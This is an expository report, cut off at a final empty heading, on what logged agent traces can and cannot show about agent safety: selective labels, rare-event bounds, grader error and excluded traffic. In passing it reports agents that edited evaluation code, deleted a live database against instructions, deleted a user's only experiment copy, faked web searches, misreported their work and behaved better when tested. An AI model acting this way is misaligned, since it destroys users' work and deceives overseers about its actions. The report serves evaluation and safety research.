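# Blind Spots in Agent Evaluations Built from Logged Deployment Traces

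## What deployment logs record and what is asked of them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. Today these systems are usually built around a large language model. Companies that offer agents keep logs of their activity and increasingly use them to judge how capable and how safe an agent is. A log-based evaluation starts from work that real people asked for, whereas a conventional benchmark starts from tasks that researchers wrote or collected. But a log-based evaluation is also limited by its log, which covers one particular agent and the people who happened to use it.

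A deployment log is made up of traces. Each trace records one agent session, including the inputs, the agent's outputs and tool calls, and what the tools returned. Some developers call this a "transcript" or "trajectory" instead. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes how tracing software typically stores a trace as a hierarchy of "spans", each a unit of activity such as a call to the model or to a tool. This kind of recording is now routine. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reported that Anthropic had added a way for developers to send traces of Claude-based agents to the monitoring tools they already use.

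A trace records a session and can be wrong about what happened outside it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", although the booking succeeded only if the airline's database holds a reservation. Harm that surfaces a week later is missing from the trace unless someone links it back to the session.

It can even be unclear where a session starts and ends. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests on its public API into sessions, so it analyses single tool calls there and follows whole sessions only in Claude Code, its coding agent. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) joins related interactions into one "work episode" because an engineering task can spread over several sessions.

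### The probability of a trace

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it has seen so far. The rule is usually probabilistic, so the same agent may act differently when given the same task twice. The policy belongs to the whole product, which includes the model and its harness, the software that feeds the model inputs and carries out its tool calls. A new system prompt or permission rule in the harness changes the policy even when the model stays the same. The logging policy is the policy of the agent that produced the traces. The target policy is the policy of the agent being evaluated, which may never have been deployed.

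Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the maker of a popular code editor, writes a coding agent in just this form. The agent receives a prompt $x$, takes actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and gets back responses $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ If $h_t$ stands for everything the agent has seen before step $t$, the policy is $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given that history. The probability of a whole trace $\tau$ with $T$ steps is then a product of three parts:

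$$P(\tau) = \underbrace{d(x)}_{\text{who arrives, with what request}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)}_{\text{what the agent does}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T} e(y_t \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{how tools and users answer}}$$

The first part, $d$, covers the request and its setting, such as the state of the user's files. The last part, $e$, covers test results, web pages, error messages and the user's replies. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version in which the environment has a hidden state that the agent sees only in part. The hidden state might include, for instance, the contents of a database the agent has not opened. The agent can act only on what it has seen, so its factors separate from the rest, and averaging over the hidden state gives back the three parts above.

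Only the middle part depends on the agent. Two agents that face the same users and tools share $d$ and $e$, so dividing the probability of a trace under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy cancels both terms. This leaves a ratio of policies, which is the importance weight that reweighting methods use.

The cancellation assumes that tools and users respond to a given action, after a given history, in the same way whichever agent took it. This assumption is safe for a compiler but less safe for people, who bring habits from earlier sessions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to more than 40% by the time they reach 750 sessions. One user may therefore read a permission request carefully, while another has the same request approved automatically.

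### A coding assistant in 100,000 sessions

In an invented example, a coding assistant meets one risky command, such as one that deletes files, in each of 100,000 logged sessions. It asks the user first in 90% of sessions and runs the command directly in 10%. In the simplest version, these probabilities are the same in every session, so the assistant is no more likely to ask when the command is more dangerous. A minor harm, such as an hour of lost work, follows in 0.1% of the "ask" cases, because users sometimes approve a bad command, and in 1% of the "run" cases.

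| What the assistant does | Sessions | Rate of minor harm | Minor harms | Irrecoverable data losses seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the user first | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 0 |
| Runs the command directly | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.19% | 190 | 0 |

The 90% and the 10% come from the policy. The two harm rates come from how users and tools respond, averaged over the requests that happened to arrive. Together they give the chance of a minor harm in one session:

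$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0019$$

Just over half of the harms come from a tenth of the sessions. Nobody has yet seen an irrecoverable loss of data, the harm the developer fears most.

Developers of real products also choose whether an agent asks before it acts, and they change that choice. For a long time, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the new default on several subscription plans, in which a classifier checks each tool call and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If the classifier counts as part of the agent, the switch changed the agent's policy, and earlier traces record the old one.

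### Three questions

A developer can ask how the deployed agent behaves on its own traffic. All three parts of the product are then the same ones that generated the log, so the work is mostly counting. If there are 190 minor harms in 100,000 sessions, the rate is 0.19%. The count depends on the grader, the person, program or model that labels each trace as containing a failure or not. If the grader misses half the harms, the measured rate would be 0.095%.

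Suppose the developer wants to know how a successor that asks less often would behave on the same traffic. Users and tools stay the same but $\pi$ changes, so the overall figure of 0.19% no longer applies. The log still helps because the old assistant ran the command directly in 10,000 sessions, which provide some evidence of what happens when an assistant does so. The log would contain no such evidence for an action the old assistant never took.

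Developers may also want to know how either agent would behave on different traffic. If the developer starts selling the assistant to people who run live databases, $d$ changes, and $e$ may change with it, since a deletion in a live database does different damage from one in a hobby project. The harm rate can then change without any change to the agent. Traffic also shifts without any decision to enter a new market. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and suspects that people returning from the holidays brought it more tightly defined work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, lists world events, new third-party tools and seasons among the causes of such shifts. Releasing a more capable agent can also shift traffic, if people bring it harder tasks.

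In practice the three are hard to separate, because a launch usually changes both the agent and the traffic. A developer who quotes last quarter's 0.19% as a forecast for next quarter's model assumes that neither change will affect the figure.

### Why developers want field data

The simplest reason to use logs is that benchmark tasks differ from what people ask agents to do. *REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several benchmarks with 76,155 logged sessions of OpenClaw, a widely used agent for developers. It sorts tasks into types and measures how far each benchmark's mix of types is from the mix in the logs, where 0 means identical and 1 means no types in common. SWE-bench, which consists of reported problems in public code repositories, scored 0.615, and WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, scored 1. WebArena's score means that OpenClaw users were doing other types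 of tasks. It does not mean that WebArena is unrealistic, as the paper points out.

Cursor found that its own engineers' tasks differ from public benchmark tasks in size and clarity. In CursorBench, a test set drawn from those engineers' sessions with agents, the median task description has 390 characters and the median solution changes 181 lines of code. In the public benchmarks Cursor examined, descriptions run from 1,185 to 3,055 characters and solutions from 7 to 10 lines. Cursor's engineers are themselves a narrow population.

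Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, looked at 4,782 sessions of software engineers using the JetBrains code editors. About a third contained three or more user messages, and in these sessions the engineers moved between asking about the code, planning, reviewing, refactoring and running things. A benchmark that gives the agent one complete bug report doesn't capture these shifts between tasks.

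Field data also include real tools, with their outages and odd outputs, and contexts that a model is less likely to take for a test. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Williams and colleagues found conventional evaluations much easier for a model to recognise as tests than real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, also notes that a developer can widen coverage by running more logged conversations, whereas a conventional suite needs someone to think of each new kind of failure and write prompts for it.

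Traces are also useful for benchmarks, because a score alone doesn't show how the agent got it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites agents that modified the evaluation code or exploited bugs in the scoring. A table of pass rates would count those runs as successes.

### From traces to evaluations

The most direct method is to score sessions as they come in. Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from the public interface for risk and autonomy. Claude rated 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as having some human involvement. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude also could not always tell whether an action was real, and several of the riskiest clusters looked like security tests that customers were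 running on their own agents.

Live scoring evaluates the deployed agent on its own traffic, so it counts a harm only after a user has suffered it. Developers can extend it to a new agent by giving that agent a share of the live traffic. The monitoring company Datadog now sells this as a product, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026). Such an experiment gives good evidence about the new agent's common behaviour, but it exposes users to an agent whose safety is still in question.

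Turning logged tasks into a fixed test set avoids that exposure. A developer takes the request from a trace, rebuilds the starting files and software, and adds a check for whether an agent has succeeded. Any number of agents can then attempt the task in isolation. This process discards most sessions. Lv and colleagues began with 110,170 OpenClaw sessions and ended with 281 tasks. They dropped, among others, sessions whose starting state they could not rebuild and tasks whose success is subjective, but kept the mix of task types close to that of the original tool-using sessions.

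*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept 109 of 11,260 sessions, just under 1%. It rejected sessions whose main product depended on private credentials, live services or the deployment of software. This rule is sensible for a test of coding skill but awkward for a test of safety, because an agent with credentials and access to a live service can do more damage than one in a sealed copy of a repository. In terms of the formula, a frozen test set keeps a selected part of $d$ and replaces much of $e$ with a reconstruction.

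Replay, broadly defined, means judging a new agent on logged tasks or logged prefixes (the part of a trace up to a chosen point) instead of live ones, so a frozen test set is one form of replay. Williams and colleagues cut off recent ChatGPT conversations after a user message and had the candidate model write the next response in place of the old model's. Graders then checked the new responses for misbehaviour, and the share of responses with misbehaviour served as a forecast for the coming release. After the release, the same graders checked the real traffic so that OpenAI could compare the forecast with what happened.

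A single response is easier to evaluate than a longer exchange, because the logged user has not yet had to react to it. Once the new agent does something the old one did not, the rest of the trace no longer fits. For example, the user's next message may correct a mistake that the new agent never made. Wu and colleagues therefore use a language model to play the user, with instructions based on what the original user wanted and when that user stepped in. Tools raise the same problem, because the log holds no result for a command that the old agent never ran, and running it for real could cause the harm that the evaluation is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate tool results for agents that write code.

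## Which cases are missing from the logs

A failure can be missing from a deployment log for four reasons. It may be so rare that it has not happened yet. It may follow only from an action that the deployed agent never takes. A filter or a person may have stopped the action before anyone could see its result. Or the failure may have happened in traffic that the developer didn't store or didn't analyse. Any of these could explain why the coding assistant's log shows no irrecoverable data losses, and each needs a different remedy. It helps to ask whether more data from the same agent and the same kind of users would reveal the failure.

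| Gap | Example with the coding assistant | Would more of the same data close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | The assistant destroys a user's files once in a million sessions | Yes, eventually |
| Actions never taken | The assistant has no tool for changing a live database, but its successor will | No |
| Outcomes cut off | A user refuses a deletion, so nobody learns what it would have destroyed | No |
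| Traffic not stored or not analysed | Business customers' sessions stay out of the analysis | No, although the missing traffic itself would |

### Rare cases and untried actions

If an assistant destroys a user's files once in a million sessions, 100,000 sessions will probably contain no example and ten million will probably contain several. OpenAI says its study of simulated deployment, in which a new model answers logged conversations, could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues expect the method to approach full coverage as the data grow without limit, but note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

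If an agent has zero probability of taking an action, that action will be missing from ten million sessions just as it is from 100,000. Similarly, Williams and colleagues warn that conversations with an old model may not bring out the risks that come with a new model's tools and abilities. A larger or better-chosen sample of the same conversations would not help.

A developer can't tell from a count of zero which of these two gaps they are facing, so they have to look at the agent as well. A permission rule in the harness can make an action impossible, whereas without such a rule a language model may give even a strange action a small probability.

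### Outcomes that someone prevented

In the running example, the assistant asks before running a risky command in 90,000 sessions. Suppose users refuse 2,000 of those commands. The trace of each refused command then contains a proposed command, a refusal and no harm. These traces accurately record the deployed product, because users' refusals are part of how it works, but they are not evidence that the 2,000 commands would have been harmless.

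Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so the recorded outcomes come from people whom judges thought safe enough to release. The "label", the outcome an evaluator wants to predict or count, exists only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

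A developer can use old traces to see which past harms a stricter filter would have stopped, but not what a more permissive filter would let through. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar problem from working with a company that wanted software to decide on small loans. If the software refused a loan that a human officer had granted, the company could check the repayment record to see whether the borrower had defaulted. It had no such record for loans that the software would have granted but an officer had refused.

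D'Amour also explains how to put a number on the uncertainty, drawing on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Let $D$ be the decision of the gate in use and $A$ the decision of the proposed gate, with 0 for "allow" and 1 for "block". If the evaluator cares only about the rate of harm, the gap between the best and the worst possible rate is

$$\text{width of the range} = \Pr(D = 1,\, A = 0)$$

This is the share of cases that the old gate blocked and the new one would allow. D'Amour's full version multiplies it by $1 + \ell$, where $\ell$ is the loss from blocking something harmless relative to the loss from allowing something harmful.

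Suppose a new gate would allow 500 of the 2,000 refused commands and leave everything else unchanged. Those 500 commands could cause anywhere from 0 to 500 harms, so the total would be between 190 and 690 harms in 100,000 sessions, or 0.19% to 0.69%. With ten times as much traffic, there would be roughly ten times as many refused commands, so the range would still be about half a percentage point wide.

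Even this calculation assumes that the developer knows which commands the new gate would allow. If the gate is a program, the developer can find out by running it over the old traces. This isn't possible if the gate is a person reading a reworded permission request, because last month's users can't decide again without remembering their first answer. The calculation also assumes that a command has the same effect no matter who approved it, although users differ in how closely they watch the agent.

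A common correction for a selected sample is to give more weight to the kinds of case it underrepresents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why this can fail here. The people who decide are trying to predict the outcome, so some cases have almost no chance of getting a label. If users always refuse to delete a folder of backups, there are no approved deletions of that kind to weight more heavily. The problem is worse for the evaluator when users judge risk well, because they then block the most dangerous actions most reliably.

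*The Selective Labels Problem* describes a partial workaround called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. It starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because their outcomes are on file. The model then selects more defendants from that group to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the evaluator compares the model's failures with that judge's. The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict judges see similar cases.

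Coding agents also have lenient users, who let the agent run without approval, but these users probably give it different tasks than stricter users do. In Claude Code they are more often experienced users, and Anthropic suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users. A developer could make the groups comparable by assigning a strict or a lenient gate at random, though the people assigned the lenient gate would bear the extra risk. D'Amour shows that the two groups together can give a narrower range for a new gate than either would alone.

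Prevented outcomes are probably common in agent logs. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls on its public interface come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In Claude Code, people who have used it for around 10 sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced people do so in around 9%. Most of these interruptions probably prevented no harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. But the trace stops at the interruption, so evaluators can't tell from it which interruptions prevented something serious.

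A sealed test environment avoids this difficulty because the evaluator can let every action run. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether groups of agents stay within what a user authorised, has a gate that sometimes asks for confirmation. No user is present, so the benchmark approves every request and records what follows. The evaluators can then replace each confirmed call's result with a block and recompute the scores as if a user had refused every request. This method can only change allowed calls to blocked ones. It also leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, whereas an agent that was actually refused might try another route.

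Medicine has a similar problem that is easier to fix. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes "verification bias", which arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients. This can make a cheaper test look more or less accurate than it is. A similar bias arises with agents when a developer sends only flagged traces to human reviewers and so never learns what the flagging system missed. Review cannot recover the result of a command that never ran, but these missed failures did happen and may be visible in the traces, so reviewing a random sample of unflagged traces would help.

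### Traffic that nobody analysed

Published studies of deployment data leave out much of the traffic for reasons of privacy, contract and engineering. Apart from a separate test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, requests through the API (the interface that outside developers use to build products) and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also dropped conversations with attached files because their software could not process them. This left about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

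Williams and colleagues say that their rates best represent this "filtered slice" of traffic. If the slice makes up a share $s$ of all traffic, the overall rate of a misbehaviour is

$$r = s \cdot r_{\text{in}} + (1 - s) \cdot r_{\text{out}}$$

The study estimates $r_{\text{in}}$, the incident rate within the slice. More conversations from the slice would make that estimate more precise but would not help estimate $r_{\text{out}}$, the rate in the rest of the traffic. As a hypothetical example, suppose the slice is 70% of traffic and has 10 incidents per 100,000 responses, while the rest has 50 per 100,000. The overall rate would then be 22 per 100,000, more than double the measured rate. It could just as easily be lower than measured if the excluded users were more careful.

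The conversations outside the slice are not a random sample. Someone may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and a conversation with an attached contract or spreadsheet is more likely to be about work. The API and Codex exclusions matter most for agents, since models are most likely to run commands and change files in those products. OpenAI compared its forecasts with real traffic after release, but that traffic went through the same exclusions, so an accurate forecast shows only that the method works on the slice.

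The separate test on coding agents fills only part of this gap. It used roughly 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, all of them sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. Neither part of the study included customers' coding sessions.

The GPT-5.4 traffic also covers only two weeks in March 2026, starting a week after release. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over the life of one model than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this variation. A two-week sample can therefore miss a failure that was common a month later.

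Anthropic's study of agents covers API customers, whom OpenAI left out, but its chart of risk against autonomy drops any cluster of similar actions with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers. These minimums help protect privacy, but they also mean that one customer running an unusual and dangerous agent could be missing from the chart, even though Anthropic's systems handled every call. The study samples tool calls, so agents that make hundreds of calls per job count for more than agents that make two.

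This gap differs from the others because the missing cases happened and somebody may hold a record of them. A developer could process attachments with better software. Business contracts and users' privacy choices exist for good reasons and are harder to change.

### The WildChat test

OpenAI has tested how much an unrepresentative log reduces accuracy. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers built it by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who agreed to the release of their conversations with identifying details removed. Outside auditors, who cannot see OpenAI's traffic, can download WildChat, but it is old and contains little agentic work. About 67% of the conversations in OpenAI's sample have two user messages or fewer, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

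OpenAI replayed roughly 100,000 of these conversations with recent models, as it had done with its own traffic. The researchers used a grader based on GPT-5 Thinking to detect misbehaviour, then compared the rates with those in ChatGPT traffic from the same model. They graded both sets the same way, so most of the difference in rates should come from the conversations.

Two published versions of the results have slightly different figures because they cover different models. The paper by Williams and colleagues covers GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Estimates from WildChat were too high or too low by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent traffic. Using the WildChat estimates to pick which of two models would misbehave less gave the right answer in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

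The blog post adds GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and tracks 19 categories of misbehaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of the WildChat estimates fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude), and that the errors were 1.86 times those from OpenAI's own data. The categories ranged in frequency over four orders of magnitude, so an estimate with this much error can still separate common failures from rare ones, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a rate had doubled.

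WildChat prompts also elicited a failure that was absent from the original conversations. GPT-5.1 had a habit, called calculator hacking, of using a web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This happened at a similar rate in its responses to WildChat prompts and in its real traffic. Old prompts can therefore expose new behaviour if they create situations where it can occur.

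Sheahan and Carroll picked out six categories as closest to agentic work: misrepresenting completed work, promising work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. The raw errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

That figure seems inconsistent with the average error of 3.6 that the same post reports across all eight misalignment categories. Six of the eight are agent-related, so errors 37 times as large should have pushed the average far above 3.6. Errors in those six were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for the noise in counts of rare events. The evidence that WildChat does worse on agent-related failures is therefore fairly good, but 37 should not be used as a correction factor for other data.

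The comparison may understate the problem for real agents. The "true" rates came from a filtered subset of conversations on ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex. Nobody in this test compared WildChat with coding-agent traffic, and Williams and colleagues say that using public data for more agentic products would need separate validation. Collecting ten times as much WildChat data in the same way would make the estimates less noisy, but the data would still be mostly short chats.

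Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found any misaligned behaviour. The ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both (a rank correlation of 0.973, where 1 is perfect agreement). This could mean that ordinary chats can reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high or, as Sheahan and Carroll more cautiously suggest, that common failures such as made-up facts drive both rankings. They don't know which explanation is right. If it is the second, the two methods could agree closely and still both miss rare failures.

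### Failures without an attacker

Public incident reports cover some of what developers' logs leave out, including failures in products whose logs outsiders never see. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events made public between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It separates real harm from demonstrations, such as a researcher's proof that an attack is possible.

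Ninety-two of the records are safety failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of those caused real harm. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. In other records, agents ran destructive commands or published something without being asked.

By the registry's breakdown, 38 of the 92 cases involve a generative AI system that itself took the action, and 34 of those caused real harm. Nearly half of the 92 come from physical autonomous systems that do not use generative AI. The 38 cases are the relevant ones for software agents, and they are enough to show that these agents can cause damage without an attacker.

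Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases designed to test resistance to attack. Every case hides an attacker's instruction in the result of a tool call, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a database through its own mistake. The cases also correspond to only three of the registry's twelve types of system: coding agents, browser agents and business assistants. A developer who relied on InjecAgent to judge safety in general would miss failures like the one at Replit. To cover such failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the conditions for recovery, with no hostile content.

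The registry is also a selected sample, because it includes an event only if someone published an account of it. Successful safeguards and near misses are seldom reported, so the 87 harmful cases out of 92 do not mean that 95% of agents' accidental failures cause harm. The searches were in English, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible. Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

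A few prolific publishers can change the share of records that involve real harm. That share is 24% among the 336 records in which a generative system took the action. It rises to 31% without one website that mostly contributes demonstrations, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. None of these percentages is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions took place without an incident.

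The same selection can produce patterns that look like findings about safety. Real harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents and in only 8% of those on agents that need approval for important actions. This difference may reflect the kinds of cases recorded rather than the approval step. Of the 25 records on approval-gated agents, 23 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm, whereas more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents come from accidents and real attacks. Kumar and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from the registry whether autonomy makes harm more likely.

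## What a record without failures shows about rare ones

The easiest case is when the agent, the users and their tasks stay the same, and the only difficulty is that the failure is rare. The coding assistant's 100,000 sessions without an irrecoverable data loss then put an upper limit on how often such losses happen, though a looser one than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every session has the same probability $p$ of a data loss and that sessions are independent, so that a loss in one makes a loss in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of $n$ sessions in a row without a loss is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. The developer can then ask how large $p$ could be before a clean record would be surprising, in the sense of having a chance below 5%:

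$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of operations. They credit it to Hanley and state it for samples of more than 30.

For the coding assistant, the limit is 3 in 100,000 sessions. At that rate, the next 10 million sessions would bring about 300 data losses, although the record is also compatible with none. The 95% describes the method's reliability in the sense that, if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of logs this size would contain no data losses. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the developer believed beforehand.

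To support a limit of one in a million, the developer needs three million clean sessions. A single loss would raise the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. The limit is much higher for any small part of the traffic. If only 1,000 of the sessions involved live databases, the limit for those sessions is 0.3%, a hundred times the overall limit.

### OpenAI's detection threshold

A developer can use similar reasoning for failures that nobody has thought of yet. Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and tests, filing them before looking at the results. Alongside forecasts for 20 known categories of misbehaviour, they predicted that GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold".

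They set the threshold as follows. The sample would contain about 700,000 items, and they assumed that their audit would find any new type that occurred at least 10 times in it. They also assumed that there would be no more than 10 new types. They accepted a 5% chance of missing any type at or above the threshold, which left 0.5% for each of the 10. The threshold $\theta$ is then the rate at which a type has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times:

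$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\ \theta) < 10] = \frac{0.05}{10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx 2.86 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

A type at the threshold would occur 20 times in the sample on average. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000 for this sample, almost seven times lower than the threshold. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten occurrences instead of one. The audit of real traffic found no new type, as predicted, but a type just below the threshold could still occur nearly 300 times in 10 million responses.

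The calculation assumes perfect recall, meaning that the audit never misses a type that occurs 10 times or more. If the audit noticed only half of all occurrences, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not recognise a type at all, no sample would be large enough to reveal it. The evidence for the audit's recall is limited. Williams and colleagues showed in retrospect that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one, fairly common behaviour. They also note that graders often need a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models may reason less openly.

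### Grader error when failures are rare

A grader's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose that 1 session in 100,000 contains a real failure. The grader has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of real failures, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. These are the expected numbers in 100,000 sessions:

| | Grader flags it | Grader does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
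| Real failure | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| No failure | 100 | 99,899 | 99,999 |

With about 100 false flags and one real case, the measured rate is a hundred times the true one. If the agent became twice as dangerous, the expected number of flags would rise from 100.9 to 101.8. Chance alone typically moves the count by about ten in either direction, so nobody would notice the increase.

Real graders of agent traces are much less accurate than this. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) had a language model audit every action in 149 recorded runs of agents doing simulated office work. It caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A version that audited only the actions chosen by tuned rules caught 72.8% and flagged 5.9%. These figures may overstate both versions' accuracy, because the test set contained only runs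 that two earlier labelling methods had agreed on.

About half of those runs were unsafe. In traffic where 1% of runs are unsafe, the same error rates would produce a measured unsafe rate of 12.5% with the full audit and 6.6% with the cheaper one. A developer who switched from the full audit to the cheaper one could believe that the agent had become almost twice as safe.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models as judges of long agent runs that people had labelled. Every judge was biased, either flagging too many correct runs or missing real failures. Checking only whether the agent completed its task can also miss failures. In one run that counted as solved, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment.

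The standard correction uses a subsample that people have labelled by hand. Let $q$ be the share of sessions that the grader flags, $s$ its sensitivity and $f$ the share of harmless sessions it flags. Then $q = sp + f(1-p)$, and solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Estimating $s$ and $f$ from the human labels works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. In the example, $q$ is 0.1009%, and the correct $f$ of 0.1% gives the true rate of 1 in 100,000. An estimate of 0.09% for $f$ would have given 12 in 100,000, and an estimate of 0.11% would have given a negative rate. To estimate $f$ to within 0.01 percentage points (one standard error), people would have to label about 100,000 harmless sessions, as many as the whole log contains. Estimates from small samples can be far off. Zhang and colleagues' cheaper version flagged 24.2% of the 33 safe runs in a validation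 set, but 5.9% of the 68 in the final test.

Another common correction takes the grader's rate over all sessions and adds the average difference between the human's and the grader's labels in the subsample. It has the same weakness, because a random subsample of 1,000 sessions would contain about one false flag and almost certainly no real failure.

For rare failures, it is better to have people check every flagged session, which in the example means reading about 101 sessions to find one real case. This removes the false flags but doesn't find failures that were never flagged. People can look for those by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions, but the rule of three applies to that sample too. If they read 1,000 sessions and find no failures, up to 0.3% of unflagged sessions could still contain one, or about 300 in the log. Reading the riskiest sessions first, which is one way to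 sample rare failures on purpose, can work better.

### Repeated users and copied tasks

The $n$ in the rule of three counts independent sessions, but the sessions in a log are rarely independent. One user may account for hundreds of them, all in the same repository with the same permissions. A scheduled job may give the agent the same task every night, and thousands of people may paste the same request from a tutorial. If the agent handles one copy of a task safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the copies add little evidence.

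In an extreme case, 2,000 users contribute 50 sessions each, and whether a session loses data depends entirely on how the user's computer is set up. The log then contains 2,000 independent observations instead of 100,000. The developer can say that at most 0.15% of users have a dangerous setup, but cannot claim that at most 3 in 100,000 sessions lose data.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that covers the cases in between. It adds one number to the failure rate $p$: the probability $\lambda$ that a failure is followed immediately by another. The chance of $n$ clean tests is

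$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda = p$, the tests are independent and this reduces to $(1-p)^n$. For larger $\lambda$ and small $p$, the limit from a clean record becomes roughly $3/(n(1-\lambda))$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average and the limit is ten times higher. The coding assistant's record would then be compatible with 3,000 losses in the next 10 million sessions. If $\lambda$ is 1, the system either fails every time or never fails, and tests after the first add no information.

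In an example about a nuclear plant's safety system, Salako and Zhao also considered an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated. They calculated the worst case, which is the lowest confidence in the system that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. As tests without failures accumulated, this confidence rose and then fell towards zero. A very long perfect record increasingly fits the explanation that the tests are too easy or that whatever checks the results is missing failures.

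The developer has to measure the clustering in an agent's log, and the minor harms are a good place to start. Independence is a reasonable approximation, at least for minor harms, if the coding assistant's 190 minor harms happened to 190 different users, but not if they happened to 20.

### Failures of a type nobody has seen

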